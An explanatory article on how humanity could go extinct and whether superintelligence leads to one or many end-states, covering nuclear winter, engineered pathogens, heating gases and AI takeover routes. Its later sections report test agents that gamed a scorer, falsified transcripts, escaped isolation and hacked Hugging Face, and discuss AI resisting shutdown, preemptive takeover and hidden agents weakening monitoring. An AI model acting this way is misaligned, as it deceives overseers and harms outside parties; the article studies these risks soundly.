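# How humanity could go extinct, and whether superintelligence leads to one end-state or several

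## What does it mean to ask how many ends a civilisation could have?

Human extinction is the death of every member of the human species. Philosophers, risk analysts and AI researchers have studied how it might happen and how likely it is. Related work covers futures in which civilisation survives, especially those in which it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and large human organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Such a civilisation might settle into a condition that lasts for millions of years. Writers disagree about whether it could reach only one such condition or several.

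The claim that humanity could go extinct in several ways is logically independent of the claim that a civilisation with superintelligence could end in any of several lasting states. People easily confuse the two because they sound alike.

A path to extinction is a causal sequence that runs from a first event to the death of all humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists candidates including nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts, badly programmed superintelligence and the misuse of self-replicating nanomachines. Different paths can lead to the same end: a virus and an asteroid would leave very different planets behind, but no humans would be alive on either.

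A single path can also lead to different ends. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that one technological breakthrough could lead either to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly describe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* how the same kind of AI process could end in a disruption that people recover from, a collapse they never recover from, a permanent loss of human influence, or extinction.

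A long list of ways to die out is no evidence that surviving civilisations have many possible futures. If asteroids were the only thing that could kill everyone, a civilisation that avoided them might still have ten lasting states open to it, and there could equally be twenty ways to die out while all survivors ended up alike. The view that nearly all sufficiently advanced civilisations end in much the same state is called the convergence thesis (Bostrom set out rival hypotheses in 1997). Extinction is itself a lasting state, so the thesis would also be true if every advanced civilisation destroyed itself.

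### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

A catastrophe can kill most people without causing extinction. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, imagines a pandemic that is always fatal and kills 95% of the world's population. Humanity is not extinct if some groups quarantine themselves in time. People live scattered across the planet, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore stress that a process that destroys every global institution still needs some further mechanism to reach the last survivors.

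An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If civilisation collapsed and a few million people lived on as subsistence farmers whose descendants never rebuilt, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. It is hard to establish that a collapse is permanent, and even a thousand years without recovery would not prove it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that one would expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why they would not (perhaps the disaster destroyed some resource that recovery requires).

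Permanent disempowerment is a narrower idea, in which humans survive but lose all real influence over the future and any way to regain it. The farmers in the last example have lost a great deal, but they are not disempowered, because they still run their own villages and can shape whatever future they have. A large, healthy and rich population would be disempowered if AI systems made every important decision and no vote, lawsuit or strike could change that. Delegating a task to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can reverse it, as when a country hands its power grid to software but can take it back.

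Disempowerment could be a lasting end-state or a stage on the way to extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that it could happen gradually, without any AI plotting a takeover, and could then plausibly lead to extinction, because keeping humans flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources.

The word "humanity" can mislead here, because Bostrom uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*. If an AI killed every human being and went on to settle the galaxy, humans would be extinct in the ordinary sense. By Bostrom's definitions, intelligent life from Earth would have survived and even prospered, and the outcome would count as what he calls flawed realisation if the machines used their power to create little of value. Baum and colleagues similarly count as "human civilization" any civilisation that traces back to present-day people, including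 one that machines run. Both definitions are reasonable for studying a civilisation over a billion years, since biological descendants would probably stop being the same species in that time anyway. But a reader who wants to know whether humans die needs the biological definition.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, defines the required level as roughly that of the median person. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, but it is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence because its skill covers a single domain.

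They define superintelligence much more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because a large enough group with modern tools could in principle build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. An AGI could do the job of an ordinary employee at a drug company, while a superintelligence could do the work of the whole company and probably of the research field around it.

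These definitions don't specify how many agents there are or what goals they have, and both affect the number of possible ends. One superintelligence on this account may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. The power it brings could belong to a singleton, meaning a world order with a single effective decision-maker at the highest level, or remain divided among several agents or value systems, which is a multipolar outcome. A highly capable AI can still be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's early illustration, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

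### Trajectories, attractors and a toy model

Baum and colleagues define the long-term trajectory of human civilisation as the path it takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. A graph can show this path, with time on the horizontal axis and some attribute of civilisation, such as population or economic output, on the vertical axis. The choice of attribute is contentious, because over very long periods even "population" may no longer apply in any familiar way.

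In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a more abstract picture. Each possible state of the world at an instant, specified in full detail, is a point in a space, and history is a path through that space. They call some regions of the space persistent states, meaning that once the world enters one, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. Human extinction is the obvious example, since humans are extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. They argue that humanity's survival is also a persistent state.

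Similarly, an end-state is a condition, or a narrow range of conditions, in which a civilisation stays for a very long time. An attractor has the further property that a system moves towards it from many different starting points, which together form its basin of attraction. Greaves and MacAskill used "attractor states" in an earlier draft and "persistent states" in the 2021 version. The newer term is safer for their purpose because a civilisation could remain for a billion years in a condition that it reached only by a fluke, and that condition would be persistent but not an attractor.

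Attractors matter because they can make the distant future easier to predict than the near future. In Bostrom's comparison, we can't tell where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but we can say with confidence where she will be after five.

The smallest model that shows all this has one variable:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(x-t)$$

Here x is a civilisation's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that capability grows or shrinks. The t on the right is a fixed threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. (The letter is awkward, since the t in dt is time. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

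Capability does not change when the right-hand side equals zero, at x = 0, x = t and x = 1. Between 0 and 1, x and 1 − x are both positive, so the product has the same sign as x − t. Capability therefore falls when x is below the threshold t and rises when x is above it.

If the threshold is 0.3, a civilisation that starts at 0.25 changes at a rate of 0.25 × 0.75 × (−0.05), or about −0.009, and shrinks towards 0, which stands for extinction. One that starts at 0.35 changes at 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.05, or about +0.011, and climbs towards 1, which stands for technological maturity, the condition in which nearly every physically possible technology is available. So 0 and 1 are attractors, and the threshold separates their basins. The threshold is also a resting point, but an unstable one, because the slightest disturbance would send a civilisation at exactly 0.3 towards 0 or 1. Ecologists use equations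 of this form for species that die out once their numbers drop below some minimum.

Starting values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.29 all lead to the same end, but 0.31 leads to the opposite one, even though it is very close to 0.29. This illustrates how convergence and divergence can coexist in one system, but nobody has measured a civilisation's x or found its t.

The equation leaves out chance, so a civilisation at 0.9 is safe for good, whereas an asteroid could knock a real civilisation back below the threshold. Because the equation has one variable and a fixed rule, x can only move in one direction from a given start. It therefore cannot produce the cycle of collapse and recovery that Bostrom counts among the possible futures, or chaos, in which tiny differences at the start produce very large ones later. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, raises the possibility that human societies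 are chaotic in the respects that matter for the long run. If they are, nobody could measure the present well enough to steer the far future. In the toy model, that problem arises only close to the threshold.

A worse fault is that the model assumes more capability always means more safety past the threshold. Much of the worry about advanced technology is that more capability can bring more danger. Bostrom describes discovery as drawing balls from an urn, in which one ball might be a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. He suggests that nuclear weapons could have been that ball if they had not required rare and expensive material. A civilisation that gained such a capability before it had the coordination to contain it would be in more danger at 0.6 than at 0.4. The labels at the two ends can also mislead. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then flourished, x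 would head for 1 even though humanity was extinct.

But the largest omission is at x = 1, where the single point for maturity may cover many different societies. Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity*, a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort never effectively ceases. He adds that even if this is right, having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone uses it. Two civilisations with the same technology could differ in who holds power, what they value and whether anybody in them is conscious.

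One could add a second variable, y, for the kind of society that a mature civilisation has. The number of end-states then depends on how y behaves once x is near 1. If y has a single resting point that it reaches from nearly every start, the convergence thesis holds among the civilisations that survive. If y has several resting points, the thesis fails, and early differences between civilisations might decide which one each of them reaches. If y never settles, maturity would last while the character of the society kept changing, so "a large technological civilisation" would be an end-state but no particular version of it would be. Lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, would end this continual change.

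The number of ends also depends on how finely we distinguish them. There are two if we ask only whether humans exist, and as many as there are possible histories if every difference of language or fashion counts. The question is worth asking only if we distinguish ends by the differences people have reason to care about, such as who is alive, how well they live and who decides, and ignore the rest.

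### Why the question presses now

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI that capable would be beyond AGI but still short of the ten-thousand-expert standard for superintelligence.

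As recently as August, three of the same forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (presumably because 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

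Much depends on that one estimate, which concerns a single company. The forecasters published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Their separate methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the usual reason for discounting such forecasts has weakened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected less progress than occurred.

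These are forecasts of capability, which is x in the toy model, and they provide no information about how many end-states are possible beyond it. They do help estimate how much time is left to find out. If the dates are even roughly right, current officeholders and companies will make many of the decisions that could determine which end-state civilisation reaches.

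## What could physically kill every human being?

More than eight billion people live on Earth, spread across every continent and many remote islands, so killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives this figure in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), and adds that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995% of the population to leave only 4,000 people.

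The last fraction of a percent of people would be the hardest to kill. Most people live in cities or on well-connected farmland, where war, infection and hunger can all reach them. The rest include islanders, people in remote highlands, submarine crews and the staff of Antarctic stations. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that for humanity to go extinct, any survivors would have to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would have to be inadequate.

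Survivors' prospects depend on where they are as well as how many there are. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 at random would leave about 800,000 people worldwide, but a town of 20,000 would have only about two survivors, who might never meet anyone else. An untouched island of 5,000 people with its own farms and fishing boats would probably have better prospects than those 800,000.

Public warnings often blur the difference between ruin and extinction. In October 2026 a Lancet Commission of 37 experts put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to human health. Benton (2026) wrote in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that either could end humanity "as we know it" by 2100, which could happen without extinction. The commission compared threats by how many years of healthy life people would lose. On that measure, a war that killed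 99% of people would count almost as heavily as one that killed everyone.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Vermeer wrote with an engineer and a mathematician, considers only the death of every human being. It starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team then looked for a counterexample involving nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and left aside whether one would try. Much of what they found applies equally to human attackers.

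### Natural hazards

Anyone who lists natural hazards and adds up their probabilities will miss the ones nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by working from how long humans have already lasted. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

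*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would have been one in ten, which makes such a rate unlikely but not absurd. A longer track record gives a lower ceiling:

| Starting point | Years survived | Ceiling if a one-in-ten fluke is the limit | Ceiling if a one-in-a-million fluke is the limit |
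|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the highest of these upper bounds is about 0.7% and the lowest is about 0.01%. The true rate could be far below all of them.

Survivorship bias might undermine this. A species that died out before it developed science could never do the calculation, so perhaps every species that does it finds a long record behind it, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the idea with several models. In one, science arrives through a single chance step that takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years. Nearly every species dies out before developing science, and the few that develop it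 do so within about 1,000 years. Their scientists would therefore see a short record, and ours is at least 200 times longer. In this model the bias raises the one-in-a-million ceiling by a factor of only about 1.2, and the one-in-ten ceiling by less than 2.

The ceilings fail if science needs a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because any species with scientists will then have survived that long, whatever its extinction rate. The paper calls this implausible because it would make earlier science practically impossible rather than just improbable. It notes that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That seems a fair reply, although making art requires much less knowledge than dating fossils.

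The known hazards are consistent with the ceilings too. Asteroids at least 5 km across arrive about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, come every 20 to 30 million years. One estimate puts supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is higher than the 1-in-87,000 ceiling on extinctions, but evidently not every eruption kills everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

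This applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel can carry a natural disease to places it would never have reached before. Even so, for natural disease to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the danger at least 14-fold.

The record sets no ceiling on the risk from hazards that our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their loosest ceiling. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and it is doubtful that a nuclear war could kill everyone.

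### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons kill directly by blast, burns and radiation. They could also kill people on the other side of the world through nuclear winter, a steep fall in temperature that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot high into the atmosphere. Rain and contact with the ground clear soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the globe. It blocks sunlight, which cools the land, reduces rainfall and makes harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

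Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, estimates the possible death toll of a nuclear war in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill up to ten times as many people as the explosions, which approaches the population of the planet.

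Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated famine deaths after a nuclear war by simulating major crops and wild-caught fish under six scenarios, which produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The largest scenario involves 4,400 weapons and 360 million direct deaths, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, so hunger would cause more than nine-tenths of the deaths. Even then, a billion or more people would probably survive.

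Every link in this chain is uncertain: how many weapons the combatants fire, what burns, how high the smoke rises, how fast rain removes it, and how farmers and governments respond. A National Academies committee that reviewed the evidence for the US Congress stressed in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that the uncertainty accumulates from one link to the next. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles hold. The committee's largest baseline scenario has 2,000, less than half the number Xia and colleagues assumed for their largest war. But the committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout, so its report can't settle how many people would die. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists remain divided about the climate effects.

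RAND concluded that an AI would have no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that even with all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. It also could not raise as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, even if it chose the places with the most fuel to burn. Toon cites the same asteroid as a warning, because it wiped out about 75% of known species. The impact shows that darkness can cause mass extinction, but it was more extreme than a nuclear war would be, and the ancestors of all living mammals survived it.

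Another RAND researcher, Geist, agrees in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but thinks a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that plausibly would, through fallout and other effects.

Survivors of a nuclear winter would mainly need food until the soot cleared. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* explores balanced diets from foods that people could still produce after the largest soot release, although it is unclear how much industry, energy and trade would remain to support them. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if a nuclear war ended all its trade, including with Australia. Humanity would go extinct only if every such place failed to keep anyone alive. The same preparations would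 help after an asteroid impact or a giant eruption, which also kill largely by blocking the sun.

### Engineered pathogens and mirror life

Unlike a bomb, which destroys one area, a pathogen copies itself and travels with the people it infects. Natural pathogens have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone. The fear is that someone could design a pathogen with properties that rarely occur together in nature, such as easy spread and very high lethality.

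In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) writes that there is a considerable chance that such a virus could exist. As evidence that near-total lethality is biologically possible, he cites a strain of the myxoma virus that kills almost every European rabbit it infects. But a fatality rate applies only to those infected, and European rabbits are still numerous.

A weapon can kill far fewer people in practice than it could in theory. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of members, some of them trained scientists. According to a historian he quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. An engineered disease might kill far more people from a small release because, unlike sarin, it can reproduce, but a group would still have to make it work outside a laboratory.

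Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality and spread quickly around the world. To cause extinction, an attacker would still have to infect communities that isolated themselves once they recognised the danger, or kill them by some other means. RAND could not determine whether such an attack was likely to cause extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, 2025).

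Survival therefore depends heavily on how early people notice an outbreak. An island may lose nobody if it closes its ports a week before the disease arrives, but closing them a week after helps very little. Pandemic surveillance provides earlier warning. Controls on the equipment that makes genetic material, and checks on the sequences customers order, could stop an attack before it began.

Isolation might not protect people from mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses only one form in its proteins and only one in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary one with every molecule reversed. These organisms remain hypothetical, but some scientists believe that immune defences would not recognise them and that they would spread unchecked, causing a mass extinction. Nielsen describes how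 many of the researchers pursuing elements of mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work.

Mirror bacteria that lived in soil and water and infected other species could reach a remote island without a human carrier, unlike a virus that passes only between people. They could also ruin the food supply of people who had escaped infection. Survivors might hold out in sealed shelters with filtered air, but they would have to grow their food indoors for as long as the bacteria persisted outside. If these predictions are right, it would be far easier to avoid making mirror bacteria than to survive them. But nobody has studied such an organism, and it might feed poorly in a world built from the opposite molecules.

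### Heating the planet

Heat can kill directly, because a person can't shed body heat when the air is too hot and humid. Warming of 20°C would make the planet largely uninhabitable for this reason, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. That is well short of a true runaway greenhouse, where the oceans evaporate and the vapour traps more heat, as probably happened on Venus. RAND judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that were still liveable, near the poles if necessary.

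The RAND team reached a different verdict on deliberate heating. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer reports that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might disprove their hypothesis, though they also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

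Nuclear war is the most familiar of the three means, but it came out as the least able to kill everyone, while the most able was one that few people discuss. The main difference is how long the effects last. People can try to outlast soot that clears within years, but nobody can stockpile food for a thousand years of lethal heat, and once the poles are too hot there is nowhere left to move.

Such a plan would be easier to stop than a pathogen, however. It would need enormous factory capacity, and the gases would mix through the whole atmosphere, where distant monitoring stations could detect them. The attacker would have to hide the production, its purpose and the resulting warming until it had released a lethal amount. If people noticed in time, they could shut the factories down.

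### Dying out slowly

None of these means would kill everyone within a day. Some would cause extinction through one continuous process, such as heat that kept rising until the last refuge became unliveable. Others might destroy civilisation first, leaving survivors who die out over generations from additional causes.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far beyond any blast zone, because modern societies built them for efficiency rather than resilience. RAND researchers add that a much smaller population with no functioning society would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. They therefore think the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survive the first catastrophe to sustain the species.

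The survival record gives some reason to doubt this. The early humans on whom Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their figures survived for hundreds of thousands of years without vaccines, granaries or electricity. If a collapse only returned people to that condition, natural hazards would probably take a very long time to kill everyone. But early humans knew how to live by hunting and gathering, which most people today do not, and their surroundings had not recently been poisoned or overheated by people.

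Gradual decline also leaves a lot of time to reverse it. A population of 800,000 that shrank by 1% every year would take more than 650 years to fall to 1,000. Something would have to keep deaths above births for some 25 generations while the survivors failed to adapt or move away. A gas that lasts for a thousand years might do that, and so might mirror bacteria, but a ruined power grid would not.

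Sienicki and Sienicki separate infertility from extinction proper. If some agent left everyone alive but unable to have children, the species would normally end when its youngest members died, about a century later. People would have that century to find a cure or some other way to reproduce, so the outcome would depend on technology as well as biology.

### What RAND thinks an AI would need

The RAND report concludes that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction by any of the report's three means. It would need extinction as an objective, because according to the report none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and keeping its activity hidden. And it would have to keep operating without human maintainers,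 because it would still need to find survivors after society had collapsed.

An AI that killed everyone would have to keep running without people, which is a serious obstacle for present-day AI. A plague it released would also kill the people who run its power stations and data centres, and RAND expected that this infrastructure would "almost certainly" shut down once enough of them had died. Better robots would reduce AI's dependence on people, and Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

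The RAND study judged each means mainly on its own, which understates what a capable attacker could do. As it acknowledges, a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. The study also considered only three means. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a critique by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligence would not be confined to methods that three people at RAND had thought of. This objection is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it doesn't identify a fourth method or show that one exists.

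The Observatory's other, stronger objection is that an AI that wanted everyone dead would not have to start by killing them. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Conquerors usually take control by breaking resistance, and an AI that had done so could then choose how to kill people and take as long as it liked. It could build robots to maintain its power supply before it harmed the people who do that work now. The argument that dispersed survivors would prevent extinction is strongest for disasters that eventually pass, because a few thousand people on a remote island can wait for the sky to clear. They would be much less safe from an AI that knew where they were and could attack repeatedly.

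## By what routes could advanced AI end humanity or human control?

An AI could kill everyone only if it first gained the power to do so, but people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe four ways these dangers could arise: an AI may pursue goals that nobody intended, a person may use an obedient AI to do harm, an organisation may deploy a system carelessly, or competition may push developers and states into risks they would rather avoid. Any of these could contribute to a sudden catastrophe or a slow loss of human influence, and several could happen at once.

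Their method is to divide each route into steps and ask what should have stopped it at each one. For a misaligned AI they list six barriers that would have to fail:

1. Developers do not give the system the goals they meant to give it.
2. Tests miss the problem.
3. Limits on what the system can reach do not hold.
4. Companies and regulators allow its use anyway.
5. Nobody stops it once the harm begins.
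6. Too little survives for people to recover.

One barrier can fail without the next one failing, since a misaligned system with no access to anything important may do little damage. Some routes skip a barrier. A terrorist with an obedient AI, for example, does not have to get past the first one. Barriers can also share a weakness, so six of them can offer much less protection than six independent ones would. Two monitoring systems that run on the same servers, for instance, may go down together.

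The scheme shows which barriers a piece of evidence applies to, though it gives no probabilities. For example, an AI cheating in a test is evidence that the first barrier can fail, but it isn't evidence about the sixth.

### Takeover by a misaligned AI

This route begins when developers train a system whose goals differ from the ones they wanted. A small difference sounds harmless, and under one condition it is. Suppose s(p) is the score that an AI's training gives to a plan p, and h(p) is the plan's real worth to people. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if the two never differ by more than ε for any available plan, then the plan with the highest score, p*, satisfies

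$$h(p^*) \ge \max_p h(p) - 2\varepsilon$$

If a score is never wrong by more than 1 point, the plan it ranks highest is at most 2 points worse than the best plan. But testers can check only some of the plans. The score might be accurate on every plan they tried, yet give 95 points to an untested plan whose real worth is minus 1,000. An AI that searches widely could find that plan and choose it over one accurately scored at 90.

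Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many goals, so an AI that plans ahead might seek them and resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a possibility to test in each system. Resources take effort to acquire, and an AI that has already finished its task may no longer need them. An incentive in an idealised model also does not show that a trained system will act on it.

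Sotala points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI might not need to escape from its makers, as it does in the usual scenario, because they might release it for profit, on principle, out of desperation or because they trust it. An AI that officially only advises a company could also end up running it if the advice had never been wrong and no manager dared to overrule it. An AI with enough skill in biological weapons, hacking or manipulation might be able to end humanity or human control without being superintelligent in every field.

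Two terms describe how much power an AI might need before it turned on people. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means enough power to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten serious global harm, with ten million or more deaths. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population, so an AI could have a major strategic advantage and still be far from able to cause extinction.

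Sotala argues that a misaligned AI might try to take over before it is sure of winning if a rival could act first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance after another year of preparation, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will shut it out during that year. Waiting gives it a 5% chance overall (0.1 × 0.5), so it does better to strike now, even though it will probably fail. In one such scenario, which Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Failed attempts would warn everyone, but they could also leave institutions too disrupted to contain the next AI.

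People might still switch the AI off. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, shutdown works if people notice the danger in time, can find all the relevant parts and can stop them without causing something worse. Shutdown becomes much harder if copies are running in several countries, or if hospitals and power grids depend on the AI.

A successful takeover could end in either extinction or disempowerment. In Sotala's version of the classic scenario, the AI eliminates humanity "as a dominant player on Earth", which leaves open whether anyone survives. Survival would depend on the AI's goals and on whether people were in its way.

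### The attack on Hugging Face

Real systems have already overcome some of these barriers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

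OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

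Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to fool it. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, while others tried to falsify the records. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat.

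The incident is most relevant to alignment. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the cheating project and were inclined to help their peers. Containment also failed, since agents that were supposed to be alone formed teams and reached another company's servers.

The evidence on oversight is also worrying. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same time for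 reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

The agents cooperated, unlike Sotala's desperate AIs, which strike early because they are competing. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. But a single unreleased model did most of the work, so the incident does not show that AIs from rival developers would cooperate.

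It also provides no evidence for the later steps of a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they falsified records for a scorer rather than for people. The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

One of the investigators thinks takeover is much closer than this suggests. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She imagines a hidden group of agents that keeps itself running inside an AI company, recruits newer models and weakens the monitoring. As the company hands over more of its work, the group comes to control how future AI is built. By then governments and armies may depend on the same systems.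 Cotra expects agents will probably be capable of the first step, a lasting hidden deployment, within six months.

The 50% is an impression rather than a measurement. The remaining steps also seem different in kind, because the agents would have to deceive people who were looking for them, keep a goal for months or years, and use control of a company to gain control of armed force. But this route avoids one of the hardest parts of the classic story. The AI doesn't need to escape or build anything in secret, because the company itself keeps supplying the computers. Other companies have had early failures like OpenAI's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

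### Misuse and accidents

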